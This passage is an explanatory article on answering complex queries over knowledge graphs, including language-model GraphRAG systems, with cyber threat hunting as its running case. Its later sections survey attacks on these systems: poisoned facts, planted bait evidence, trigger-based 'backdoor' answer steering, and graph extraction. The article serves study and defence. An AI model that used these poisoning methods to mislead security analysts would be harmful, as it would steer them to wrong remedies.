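# Security risks of systems that answer complex queries over knowledge graphs, with threat hunting as the main case

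## What a knowledge graph is and how a system answers queries over it

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between entities, which are named things such as a person, a drug or a piece of malware. The labels are called relations, and a link together with its two entities is called a fact, or triple. The triple (DDoS, launch-by, Mirai) records that the malware Mirai launches distributed denial-of-service attacks, which swamp a server with traffic from many machines at once. *Neural Graph Reasoning* (Ren, Galkin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, gives the usual formal definition of a knowledge graph as G = (E, R, S), where E is a set of entities, R is a set of relations and S is a set of facts, each of which is a triple from E × R × E. Virtual assistants, recommender systems and financial firms' fraud detection systems use knowledge graphs.

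Security teams have begun to use knowledge graphs too. In *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Xi, Du and colleagues (2023) used public records of software flaws, attack techniques and remedies to build a graph for cyber threat hunting, the search for intruders and malware inside a network. It holds 178,000 entities, 23 relations and 996,000 facts. An analyst describes what they found on the network, and the system returns the flaw that the intruder probably exploited, or a way to fix it. A false fact or a misleading question can distort the result at any step between the description and the answer.

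### From a question to a query

Take the running example of Xi and colleagues: "how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks?" BusyBox is a bundle of Unix tools common on routers, cameras and other small devices. The malware in question is Mirai, and the remedy is a credential reset, which means replacing the device's passwords. As a logical formula the question reads:

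q = V? . ∃V : target-by(BusyBox, V) ∧ launch-by(DDoS, V) ∧ mitigate-by(V, V?)

The query finds every V? that mitigates some V, where V both targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks. BusyBox and DDoS are the anchors, the entities the analyst names and the system starts from. V is a variable, an unknown entity between the anchors and the answer. V? is the target, the answer the analyst wants. Each relation followed from one entity to the next is a hop, so V? is two hops from either anchor.

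A conjunctive query is one that uses only "there exists" and "and". *Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (Hamilton, Bajaj and colleagues, 2018) also requires that the query's links run without loops from the anchors to a single target. Conjunctive queries are a type of complex logical query. Complex logical queries chain several relations and may also combine conditions with "or" and "not".

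The analyst never mentions Mirai, so the system has to find it, and whether the remedy works depends on which malware the system assigns to V. Brickerbot also attacks BusyBox devices, but a credential reset does nothing against it. The condition about DDoS attacks distinguishes Mirai from Brickerbot.

### Exact matching

A conventional graph database answers by looking for entities that fit the pattern. In SPARQL, a standard query language for such databases, the question looks roughly like this:

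```
SELECT ?remedy WHERE {
  BusyBox  target-by    ?malware .
  DDoS     launch-by    ?malware .
  ?malware mitigate-by  ?remedy
}
```

The engine returns a remedy only if all three facts are in the store, which makes each answer easy to trace. It also makes the method brittle, because deleting (DDoS, launch-by, Mirai) removes the answer even though Mirai itself has not changed.

Real graphs are missing many facts. According to the survey by Ren and colleagues, 93.8% of people in Freebase, a large general graph, have no recorded place of birth and 78.5% have no recorded nationality. In Wikidata, about half of all artists have no recorded date of birth. Each additional hop in a query is another chance to run into a missing fact. The survey gives the example of a query for the universities where the Turing Award winners in deep learning work. In its small sample graph, the stored links lead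 only to Toronto. Montreal and New York University are also correct answers, but a single missing link keeps each from being found. The literature calls Toronto an "easy" answer and the other two "hard" ones.

Predicting all the missing facts first and then matching exactly makes the graph denser. Ren, Hu and Leskovec (2020) point out in *Query2box* that a denser graph increases the computation needed for matching, which already grows exponentially with the size of the query.

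### Learned answering with points

The alternative is to learn an embedding, which is a position in a numerical space, for every entity and to compute one for the query in the same space. Training places the entities that answer a query close to it, so the system answers a query by finding the entities nearest to it. Hamilton and colleagues developed this approach for conjunctive queries with GQE (graph query embeddings), which represents each entity and each query as a single point.

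GQE needs two operators. *Projection* follows a relation. It takes the point q of an entity, or of a half-finished query, and moves it to where the entities at the other end of relation r should be:

P(q, r) = M_r q

Here M_r is a matrix that the system learns for relation r. A simpler variant just adds a learned vector, P(q, r) = q + r. *Intersection* handles "and". It takes several points and produces one that should stand for the entities common to all of them:

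I(q₁, …, qₙ) = W Ψ(NN(q₁), …, NN(qₙ))

NN is a small neural network, Ψ a function such as the mean or the minimum in each coordinate, and W another learned matrix. The BusyBox question then takes four steps:

1. Project BusyBox along target-by, giving a point q₁ for the malware that attacks it, and project DDoS along launch-by, giving q₂.
2. Intersect q₁ and q₂ to get q₃, which should lie near Mirai.
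3. Project q₃ along mitigate-by to get q₄.
4. Rank all entities by their closeness to q₄. GQE measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

The system learns the operators and the positions together from queries with known answers, by moving right answers closer to the query than wrong ones. Some wrong answers are near misses that meet one condition but fail another, as Brickerbot would here. On a biomedical graph, for queries with no intermediate unknowns, GQE had an AUC (the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one) of 0.989. Against near misses, which are much harder, its AUC fell to 0.743, where guessing would give 0.5. A learned query evidently enforces "and" much less strictly than SPARQL does.

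### Boxes instead of points

A single point is an awkward stand-in for a set. Two pieces of malware attack BusyBox in the example, and in a real graph there may be hundreds. Ren and colleagues therefore made the query a box in their method Query2Box, with entities remaining points. A box p has a centre Cen(p) and an offset Off(p), which is half its width in each dimension, and it contains every point v with

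Cen(p) − Off(p) ≤ v ≤ Cen(p) + Off(p)

An anchor starts as a box of size zero. Projection adds the relation's centre to the box's centre and the relation's offset to the box's offset, so the box moves and grows. Intersection takes a weighted average of the centres, with learned weights, and shrinks the smallest offset by a learned factor between 0 and 1. The distance from an entity to the query has two parts:

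dist = dist_outside + α · dist_inside, with 0 < α < 1

The first part measures how far the entity lies beyond the edge of the box. The second measures the distance from the centre to the entity, or to the edge if the entity lies outside. Because α is small, any entity within the box counts as close.

An invented two-dimensional map illustrates both methods. BusyBox is at (0, 0), DDoS at (0, 4), Mirai at (4, 2), and Brickerbot at (4, 0). A botnet that launches DDoS attacks but does not target BusyBox is at (4, 4). The relation target-by shifts a point by (4, 1), launch-by shifts it by (4, −1), and mitigate-by shifts it by (3, 0).

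With points, BusyBox moves to (4, 1), halfway between the two pieces of malware that attack it. DDoS moves to (4, 3), halfway between Mirai and the other botnet. If intersection is the plain mean, the result is (4, 2), which is Mirai's position. The last projection gives (7, 2).

With boxes, let target-by and launch-by each add an offset of 1.5 in both dimensions. The first box then runs from 2.5 to 5.5 across and from −0.5 to 2.5 upwards, and holds Mirai and Brickerbot. The second has the same width, runs from 1.5 to 4.5 upwards, and holds Mirai and the other botnet. With equal weights and a shrinking factor of one third, the intersection is a box around (4, 2) with offset 0.5, and only Mirai is inside. Suppose mitigate-by adds another 0.5. The final box has its centre at (7, 2) and offset 1. With α = 0.2, and distances as sums over the two coordinates, three candidate remedies come out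 as follows:

| Remedy | Position | Distance to the point | Distance to the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential reset | (7.5, 2) | 0.5 | 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Hardware replacement | (7, 0) | 2 | 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2 |
| Vendor patch | (7, 5) | 3 | 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 |

Both methods rank credential reset first. Neither calculation looked up the fact (DDoS, launch-by, Mirai), so learned answering still gives the same answer if that fact is missing from the store, provided that Mirai's other facts have placed it among similar malware at about (4, 2).

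If credential reset is removed from the map, SPARQL returns nothing, but the learned systems rank hardware replacement first, at distance 2 or 1.2. The box is now empty, which could in principle serve as a warning, but a system that only ranks entities by distance does not use it.

The union of two boxes is usually not a box, so Query2Box rewrites a query to put every "or" last. It then answers each branch separately and scores each entity by its distance to the nearest branch's box. It has no operator for "not".

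### Combining single-link predictions

*Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* (Arakelyan, Daza and colleagues, 2020) introduced CQD, a method that trains only a link predictor, a model that scores how likely any single triple is to be true, from 0 to 1. To answer a query, CQD scores each link separately and combines the scores by multiplying them or taking the smallest, so it doesn't need to give the query a position in the embedding space.

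Suppose the predictor gives 0.9 to Mirai targeting BusyBox, 0.8 to Mirai launching DDoS attacks and 0.9 to credential reset as a remedy for Mirai. The product is 0.648 and the minimum is 0.8. For Brickerbot and hardware replacement, the scores might be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. The product is then 0.081 and the minimum 0.1, so one low score is enough to give the candidate a low total under either method. Trying every combination of entities would take too long, so CQD uses beam search, which keeps only the few best candidates for each unknown before moving on.

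Training this way requires far fewer examples. On FB15k, a benchmark drawn from Freebase, single links make about 960,000 training examples, compared with 65 million for the range of queries on which GQE and Query2Box train. CQD was still more accurate on the harder benchmark FB15k-237, where it ranked the right answer in the top three in 29% of cases, compared with 27% for Query2Box and 23% for GQE. Those figures date from 2020, and newer methods have built on the same idea. *Similarity-Constrained Reweighting for Complex Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (2026) groups CQD with *QTO*, *GNN-QE* and *UltraQuery*, three methods that pass a score for every entity in the graph from one step to the next.

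CQD also lets an analyst see which entity filled each unknown in the query. These entities can be wrong even when the final answers are correct. When asked which international organisations include Thomas Aquinas's country of nationality, CQD gave four correct organisations as its top four answers, but it had reached them through the wrong country. An analyst who saw only the final list would have had no reason to suspect the error.

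### A ranking is not a set of answers

Like the small map, all these methods can return answers even if no entity in the graph meets every condition of the query, as van Bakel, Aleksiev and colleagues (2021) observe in *Approximate Knowledge Graph Query Answering*. The methods rank all entities, and somebody has to choose a cutoff for the answers. A stored fact is not guaranteed a high rank. Ren and colleagues note this in their survey and illustrate the general problem with a made-up ranking for the Turing Award question, in which a pair that names the University of Montreal as the prizewinner and Geoffrey Hinton as its employer ranks above a correct answer.

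*ConRAD* (Horchidan, Zeiher and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of answering on a query with 750 true answers. Exact matching found 13% of them and returned nothing false. Learned inference without tuned cut-offs found 92%, but only 58% of what it returned was true. In a chain of steps, a later condition may still remove a false candidate, but no later step can restore a true one that an early step dropped. The paper's own system combines stored facts with predictions and uses a sample of queries with known answers to set a cut-off for each step. On the same query, it met its target of finding at least 90% of the true answers, and 94% of its results were true. That target is guaranteed only on average over queries like those in the sample, not for any particular query.

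Many learned methods must train on every part of the graph and often fail on entities or relations that appear later, as *InductWave* (2026) notes. This is a problem for threat hunting because new malware appears all the time.

### Measuring accuracy: MRR and HIT@5

Research on attacks and defences often uses two scores, which run from 0 to 1 and depend only on the rank of the right answer. *Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) is the average, across queries, of one divided by that rank. *HIT@5* is the share of queries with the right answer in the top five.

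Suppose a system answers three queries and places the right answers first, second and tenth:

MRR = (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3 = 1.6 / 3 ≈ 0.53

HIT@5 = (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.67

If the third answer moves from tenth place to fifth, HIT@5 rises to 1, while MRR rises only to 0.57. HIT@5 is the same whether the right answer is first or fifth, so MRR matters more to an analyst who acts on the top suggestion. When a query has several right answers, Ren and colleagues rank each one against the wrong answers only, average the scores within the query, and then average over queries.

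With no attacker present, the threat-hunting system of Xi and colleagues, which uses Query2Box, reached an MRR of 0.95 and a HIT@5 of 0.99 on questions about remedies. Their medical system, which uses GQE, reached an MRR of 0.71 and a HIT@5 of 0.89 on questions about treatments. They had removed the facts behind the test queries beforehand, so the systems had to answer without them. The shape of the graphs probably explains part of the difference in scores. A remedy in the threat graph links to 0.64 vulnerabilities on average, while a treatment in the medical graph links to 16.2 diagnoses, which leaves far more room for confusion. One weakness of such benchmarks is that both scores are calculated from the ranks of right answers, so they can't measure whether a system would correctly return nothing when a query has no right answer.

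### Language models over graphs

In a newer family of systems, a language model reads a stored graph to answer questions asked in ordinary words. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) defines the task as following a chain of facts from an entity named in the question to the answer. In one well-known method, Think-on-Graph (ToG), the model looks at the links that leave the starting entity, follows the promising ones, and repeats until it judges that it has enough facts to answer. For the BusyBox question, it might list the malware that targets BusyBox, check which of it launches DDoS attacks, and then look up the remedy. Missing facts break these chains, as they break SPARQL queries. To repair them, *Explore-over-Graph* uses embeddings to suggest the missing links. Among the methods that *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) compares, one has the language model generate the links and another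 retrieves text to supply them. Researchers commonly test such methods on WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions, two sets of questions over Freebase, after deleting facts from the graph at random. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026), for example, uses versions with 40% of the triples removed.

GraphRAG builds its graph from documents. It extends retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages that resemble the question and gives them to a language model together with the question. RAG works poorly when one report connects Mirai to BusyBox and another names the remedy, because neither passage contains the whole chain. A GraphRAG system therefore cuts the documents into passages, has a language model list the entities and relations in each, and merges mentions of the same thing into one graph. In the design that Microsoft researchers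 published under this name in 2024, the system also groups closely linked entities, and a model writes a summary of each group. To answer a question, the system finds the matching parts of the graph, collects the neighbouring facts, source passages or summaries, and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Variants differ in what they collect. HippoRAG, which *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* uses as its example of graph RAG, spreads relevance scores from the question's entities along the graph's links to choose passages. The graph contains whatever the model extracted, including any falsehoods in the documents and any mistakes the model made in reading them.

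## How these systems go wrong without an attacker

A threat-hunting system can give an analyst the wrong remedy even when no attacker is involved. The graph may lack a fact, or contain a false or outdated one. The system may fill in a missing fact incorrectly. A language model may translate the analyst's question into a query with a different meaning. Any of these errors can put the same wrong remedy at the top of the list, but each needs a different fix.

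### Missing facts

Security graphs have the same gaps as the public records they are built from. A central source is the list of CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), in which each record gives one publicly known software flaw an identifier and a description. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), copies each new record within about an hour. Its analysts then "enrich" the record by adding a severity score, the type of weakness and a machine-readable list of the affected products and versions. That list can supply the graph's links between flaws and products.

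NIST no longer tries to enrich every record. A backlog began in February 2024, when the contract for the analysts' work lapsed. *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, 2026) reports that it grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. In April, NIST (2026) announced that it would enrich only the records that meet its priority criteria, and would move backlogged records from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that disclosures in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. At its 2025 pace, NIST would enrich well under half of them.

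According to Poleg's *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated*, the share of published CVEs with an NVD severity rating fell from over 90% in early 2024 to about an eighth in August 2026. Most records still have a score from the organisation that reported the flaw, and NIST has deliberately stopped routinely scoring those flaws itself, so the drop overstates the loss of severity data. The NVD's lists of affected products are harder to replace. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, stopped producing its own lists in December 2024, partly because they took so long to prepare, and NIST is now the only government source.

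Suppose someone reports a new flaw in a network camera, but nobody adds the list of affected products. The graph then contains the flaw and the camera but no link between them. An analyst who asks which flaws affect the camera gets only the five older ones and can't tell from the list that a sixth is missing. Missing links are worse for queries with "not". If the analyst asks which devices have no known flaw, the answer will include any vulnerable device whose links to its flaws are all missing.

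NIST gives priority to flaws that attackers are already using, which CISA catalogues, so none of these are in the backlog. Still, the inspectors checked 226 of the catalogued flaws and found that 34% had each taken the NVD longer to enrich than the inspectors' own limit of one weekday. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and users can request enrichment by email. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, an AI tool for enrichment that the agency has not yet released.

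### Wrong and stale facts

A record can go out of date after an analyst enriches it. For example, a manufacturer may discover that a flaw in its newer firmware also affects older versions, and amend the CVE record. NIST used to re-analyse every amended record. Since April 2026 it has done so only when it knows that the change materially affects the enrichment data, or when a user asks and it agrees. Until NIST re-analyses the record, the graph may link the flaw only to the newer firmware, and a hunter whose camera runs an older version may wrongly rule the flaw out. NIST marks such records "Modified After Enrichment" and warns that the added data may need amendment, but a graph built by copying only the links omits that warning.

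Other facts are wrong from the start. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CVE list, has acknowledged that 87% of its own recent records have inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). MITRE attributes the errors to an old system that it plans to retire in 2027. When a hunter asks which flaws were public before a break-in, a wrong date can exclude the flaw that the intruder used.

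Severity scores are less clear-cut, because assessors disagree about them. The inspectors had pairs of their own cybersecurity specialists independently score 69 flaws under the industry's standard scheme, and the two specialists chose identical settings for only eight. The test is strict, since a difference in any one setting counts as disagreement, and NIST replies that its own analysts train for months and double-check every score. But if a graph stores one score per flaw, users can't see that the score is one assessor's judgement, and the results of a query for "critical flaws only" depend on who scored the flaws.

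### Gaps filled badly

Learned query answering infers answers when the graph is missing facts, and those answers can be wrong. Training may well place Brickerbot close to Mirai, since both attack BusyBox devices. If the graph records no remedy for Brickerbot, the system may wrongly suggest a credential reset, which is the remedy for Mirai.

Published scores don't show clearly how often such guesses succeed. *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined the two benchmarks that researchers use most, FB15k237 and NELL995. For every answer to every test query, it counted how many of the links between the anchors and the answer were missing from the training graph. The question about BusyBox and DDoS attacks, for example, has three links, but if the graph already records that Mirai targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks, the system only has to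 predict one link, the one to the remedy.

Most of the test answers needed only one predicted link, so an average score over them mostly measures single-link prediction. For questions of the BusyBox shape (two conditions on an unknown, then one hop), 96.7% of the answers in FB15k237 needed only one predicted link, and 0.1% needed all three. Excluding query types that need only one link by definition, the share of one-link answers ranged from 86.8% to 98.3% in FB15k237 and from 49.5% to 98.5% in NELL995.

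Gregucci and colleagues then scored the methods separately by the number of missing links. The table gives MRR on FB15k237. ConE represents queries as cones instead of boxes, and CLMPT passes messages between the parts of a query.

| Method | BusyBox shape, one link missing | BusyBox shape, all three missing | Three-hop chain, one link missing | Three-hop chain, all three missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
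| GNN-QE | 0.192 | 0.034 | 0.120 | 0.048 |
| UltraQuery | 0.189 | 0.081 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| ConE | 0.138 | 0.056 | 0.110 | 0.026 |
| CQD | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.078 | 0.018 |
| QTO | 0.253 | 0.081 | 0.158 | 0.050 |
| CLMPT | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.113 | 0.040 |

Some of the fall occurs because errors compound over several links. A predictor that gets each link right 80% of the time, independently, gets three in a row right only 51% of the time. The scores for three missing links are also based on very few answers, so the ranking of the methods there means little. For more reliable scores, Gregucci and colleagues built new versions of both benchmarks, marked "+H", with equal numbers of answers at each level of difficulty. On queries that combine three conditions, QTO's MRR fell from 0.546 on the old FB15k237 to 0.101 on the new one.

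They also tested how much stored facts contribute by making a single change to CQD, which gave the maximum score to any link already in the training graph. On questions of the BusyBox shape, this raised CQD's MRR from 0.207 to 0.240, higher than every purely learned method they tested. Looking up known facts and guessing one link was enough to match or beat much more elaborate systems.

A third new benchmark, ICEWS18+H, is closer to a threat hunter's situation. It is built from dated records of political events, and systems are trained on the earliest 80% of the facts and tested on the latest 10%. The usual benchmarks hide facts at random, so the hidden facts are as old as the rest. On ICEWS18+H, the best MRR was 0.166 for a single missing link, compared with 0.467 on FB15k237+H, and 0.026 for two-hop chains. Gregucci and colleagues call the dated benchmark much harder for all types of query,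 but their results contradict this for queries that only combine conditions. With three conditions, GNN-QE scored 0.265 on ICEWS18+H and 0.088 on FB15k237+H. Chains look like the greater worry for new malware, because an analyst usually has to go from the evidence to the malware and then to the remedy.

None of these tests used a security graph, and the links in the threat graph of Xi and colleagues may be easier to predict. But Query2Box's high MRR on that graph doesn't show how well the system would do on malware the graph has almost no information about.

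### What a high score is worth

If learned systems really infer missing facts, they ought to beat a method that learns nothing. Brunink, Daza and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Still Counts*, tried this with query relaxation, which loosens a query's conditions until something matches. Their example asks where Aaron Judge's baseball team is located, in a graph that lacks both his team and the team's location. The method works in three steps:

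1. Replace Aaron Judge with "anyone" and count the paths from any player, through any team, to each country. In the example the USA and Canada get five each, Mexico three, and France and Spain one each.
2. Break ties by keeping only the last relation and counting everything located in each country. The USA has 100 and Canada 80, so the USA moves ahead. France and Spain still tie at 50.
3. Break the remaining ties by the total number of links that point to each country, which puts France ahead of Spain.

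The method correctly ranks the USA first, but it would give the same ranking for any other player because it discarded the name at the start. In threat hunting, it would likewise ignore the malware's name and recommend the most common remedy for malware in general. If that remedy is a credential reset, the method would answer the Mirai question correctly and the Brickerbot question wrongly.

Brunink and colleagues compared relaxation with five learned methods (GNN-QE, UltraQuery, CQD, ConE and QTO) on the three "+H" benchmarks, using seven types of query. They conclude that no learned method consistently beats relaxation. That is true, but it makes relaxation sound stronger than it was, because QTO lost only one of its 21 comparisons, by 0.037 to 0.039. Relaxation did best on long chains. On three-hop chains in FB15k237+H it scored 0.039, while the learned methods ranged from 0.024 to 0.040.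 On BusyBox-shaped questions the best learned method was far ahead on every benchmark, with 0.135 against 0.053 on FB15k237+H and 0.226 against 0.065 on NELL995+H.

The two approaches' top-ranked answers also overlapped little, and combining the two rankings consistently improved accuracy. So the learned methods do something other than count paths, and they miss answers that counting finds. Relaxation favours entities that many similar paths reach, which makes it poor at finding a remedy that only one piece of malware requires.

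A high benchmark score or a high rank is weak evidence about any one answer, so it helps an analyst to know which parts of the answer the system looked up and which it guessed. For CQD, *CQD-SHAP* (Abbasi and Heindorf, 2025) runs the query with every combination of lookup and prediction, and calculates how many places predicting each condition adds, on average, to an answer's rank. In the paper's example, a system wrongly returns insulin for a query about drugs that doctors prescribe for diabetes and that cause kidney toxicity. If prediction contributed 10 places on the diabetes condition and 450 on the toxicity condition, the user would know to look for the error in the toxicity condition. In the BusyBox case, a large contribution from "launches DDoS attacks" would be a reason to check whether anyone has seen the malware launch one.

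### Questions translated into the wrong query

Many analysts don't write SPARQL, so language models increasingly write their queries for them. Suppose the model translates the BusyBox question but leaves out the condition about DDoS attacks. The query then also returns remedies for Brickerbot, which the analyst didn't ask for, even though every fact in the graph is right and the database matched the query exactly. The model can make this mistake even if nobody has reworded the question to cause it.

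Questions that combine conditions seem especially prone to such errors. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) tested LinkQ, a system that guides a language model through writing a graph query. LinkQ correctly answered 91.7% of questions that compare things, but only 54.2% of those that require two or more conditions to hold at once. GPT-4 correctly answered 12.5% of the latter. Current models are much stronger, so the gap between the question types is more informative than the percentages.

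A language model could check the query as a safeguard. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad, 2026) tested this on 90 queries for a small film graph, written in Cypher, another query language, with faults planted in 75 of them. Five models had to explain each query and flag anything wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model caught 89% of the faulty queries, o1-preview 88%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 85%, o3-mini 77% and a smaller DeepSeek model 68%. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025.

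Detection rates varied widely by type of fault. Every model caught absurd labels, such as an actor who "eats" a film, and conditions that contradict each other. When a query left out an entity's type and gave its variable a misleading name, only Claude caught more than half (79%). Three of the five models also missed some reversed relations, although their instructions told them to look for these. In a threat graph, a reversed relation could turn "which malware uses this tool?" into "which tools use this malware?" The smaller DeepSeek model also wrongly objected to 7 of the 15 correct queries, and Claude to 5.

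A more basic limit is that the models in this test were given the query but not the question behind it, so they could judge only whether the query made sense. The BusyBox query still makes sense without its DDoS condition. To catch that error, somebody has to compare the query with what the analyst meant, and Pusch and colleagues designed their system to let the user do this. In their example, a user asks who wrote "graphclust", and the model searches for a publication of that name and finds nothing. The user sees a publication mentioned in the explanation and replies that graphclust is a software package, and the corrected query returns the author.

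That works only if the explanation is complete. The models' one-sentence summaries were accurate and complete for between 52% and 77% of the queries, and a common mistake was leaving out a year that the query specified. A hunter who reads only the summary might not learn that the search covered flaws from a single year.

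## Kinds of attack: aims, access and knowledge

An attacker can cause many of the same failures on purpose, and can choose which questions go wrong. Xi and colleagues describe such attackers by their aims, access and knowledge. They also present ROAR (Reasoning Over Adversarial Representations), a family of attacks with a particular combination of the three.

### What the attacker wants

Let Q be all the queries that users might put to the system, and Q* the ones the attacker wants to affect.

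In a *chosen-answer attack*, the attacker picks a trigger p*, which is a pattern of entities and relations, and an answer a*. The attacker wants the system to return a* for every query that contains the trigger. Q* is the set of these queries.

In a *wrong-answer attack*, the attacker wants the system to answer the queries in Q* wrongly and doesn't care what it returns instead.

Both definitions add that the attack should have little effect on queries outside Q*, which also helps to hide it. If one query in a hundred contains the trigger and the attack makes the system fail on all of them, the system's average HIT@5 falls by at most 0.01.

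In the example that Xi and colleagues give, the chosen answer is "credential reset" and the trigger is

p* = BusyBox —target-by→ V —mitigate-by→ V?

Any request for a remedy against malware that targets BusyBox contains this pattern, whatever other conditions it includes:

| Question | Contains the trigger? | Right answer | Answer the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks? | Yes | Credential reset (Mirai) | Credential reset |
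| How do I mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox and permanently disables devices? | Yes | Hardware replacement (Brickerbot) | Credential reset |
| Which malware targets BusyBox? | No | Mirai and Brickerbot | No change |

The attack does no harm in the first row, where the chosen answer happens to be right, but it harms people dealing with Brickerbot.

Mirai and Brickerbot are both real malware. Mirai breaks into devices by trying 62 common default usernames and passwords. CISA's *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets* (2016) explains that Mirai exists only in a device's working memory, so a reboot clears it, but the device can quickly be reinfected unless the owner also changes the password. Brickerbot guesses passwords too, but once inside, it corrupts the device's storage and tries to delete all its files. Changing the password doesn't repair this damage. Radware's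 *"BrickerBot" Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service* (2017), the report that Xi and colleagues cite, explains that this type of attack can force the owner to replace or reinstall hardware.

But changing the factory password is also the first precaution Radware recommends against Brickerbot, because it can keep the malware out. A credential reset can't repair a device that Brickerbot has already disabled, but the relation mitigate-by doesn't distinguish prevention from repair, so a graph could list the reset as a remedy for Brickerbot without containing anything false. The attacker's answer is wrong only if the analyst wants to repair a dead device rather than protect a working one. This example is only an illustration, and the threat-hunting experiments use a different trigger, which concerns flaws in Google Chrome.

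The two aims also need different scores. Xi and colleagues measure how far a* rises in the ranking for a chosen-answer attack, and how far the right answers fall for a wrong-answer attack. If the attacker's choice, credential reset, ranks first and the right answer, hardware replacement, ranks second, the chosen-answer attack has succeeded completely. The right answer is still in the top five, though, where an analyst who reads down the list would see it.

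### The labels "backdoor" and "targeted"

Xi and colleagues call the chosen-answer attack a "backdoor" attack and the wrong-answer attack a "targeted" attack. But in *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a "targeted" attack produces a specific wrong answer that the attacker chose, and an "untargeted" attack produces any wrong answer. Changjiang Li and Ting Wang are named on both papers, so even one research group's results are easy to misread. Xi and colleagues also seem to use "targeted" in this second sense when they list "both targeted and untargeted attacks" among ROAR's features.

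NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning differs again. In it, targeted poisoning changes a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs, which could describe either of ROAR's aims. In a backdoor attack, the attacker must add a pattern to both the training data and the inputs that the finished model receives. ROAR can work without altering those inputs, because the analyst's own question already contains the trigger. The closest match to ROAR is probably subpopulation poisoning, which affects all inputs that share certain features.

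### What the attacker can touch

ROAR's attacker can reach the system through the facts or the question. *Fact poisoning* means getting false facts into the graph, either directly or through the documents it is built from. Threat graphs are exposed to this because they must take in new reports quickly, often from open sources. ROAR's attacker can only add facts, and only a limited number.

*Bait evidence* consists of true or staged observations that the attacker plants to make the analyst add misleading conditions to the query. The attacker doesn't need access to the analyst's computer. Xi and colleagues suppose that Brickerbot's author makes it launch DDoS attacks in addition to disabling devices. The analyst sees both behaviours and asks about malware that targets BusyBox, disables devices and launches DDoS attacks.

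Before the change, Brickerbot met both of the analyst's conditions and Mirai met only one. Now, according to the graph, each meets two of three. A learned system may then rank Mirai's remedy first. Exact matching would return nothing, because no malware in the graph meets all three conditions, so the analyst would at least know that something didn't fit.

Xi and colleagues allow the attacker to add evidence but not to remove any. This severely limits attacks on systems that use exact matching, because an extra "and" condition can only shorten the list of answers. Bait evidence alone can therefore remove the right remedy from the list but can't add a new one. In learned systems it can do both, because an extra condition moves the whole query to a different position.

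Poisoned facts can affect everyone whose question contains the trigger, as long as the facts remain in the graph. Bait evidence affects only the analysts who investigate that malware, but it doesn't change the graph, so checking the graph's facts won't reveal it. An attacker can also combine the two.

Other researchers assume the attacker has more access. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, study an attacker who can write directly to the database, and so can alter or delete facts as well as add them. One of the attackers in *GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both rewords the user's query and deletes facts.

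### What the attacker knows

The attacker may have full, partial or no knowledge of the graph and of the models that answer queries over it. Partial knowledge of the graph means having an incomplete copy, called a surrogate graph. This is realistic when the original draws on public records. Partial knowledge of the models means knowing, for example, that the system represents queries as boxes, but not how its neural networks are built. ROAR assumes partial knowledge of both. NIST calls such attacks "gray-box". They fall between white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge, and black-box attacks, which assume almost none.

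An attacker may also know something about the queries used in training or those that users will ask later. Xi and colleagues state that ROAR's attacker knows neither. This assumption fits fact poisoning, which has to work on any query containing the trigger. It fits bait evidence less well, because ROAR computes the bait separately for each query. A malware author could still guess much of the query, since the analyst writes it based on what the malware does.

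### Copying the graph, or making it useless

Some attackers want to copy a graph's contents rather than change its answers. Xi and colleagues discuss copying a graph by querying it, but only as a way to prepare an attack. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) considers an attacker who can't see the graph, the documents or the language model's parameters, and who tries to extract text, entities and relations by asking questions. If a company had added its own equipment to a threat graph, an intruder who copied the graph could learn which devices the company runs and which flaws affect them.

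Another aim is to make the whole system useless. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who wants to change the answers to specific queries from one who makes small edits to the source documents to degrade reasoning across many. NIST classes such indiscriminate damage as an attack on availability. As early as 2006, security researchers misled a system that learned to recognise computer worms, using fake network traffic to distort what it learned. NIST notes that operators can usually detect such attacks by monitoring standard accuracy scores, because the scores fall sharply. That check is much weaker against ROAR, which is designed to leave the answers to other queries unchanged.

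Attackers can also cut off access without changing any data. The NIST taxonomy includes energy-latency attacks, which require only the ability to send queries.

### Attacks on a single missing link

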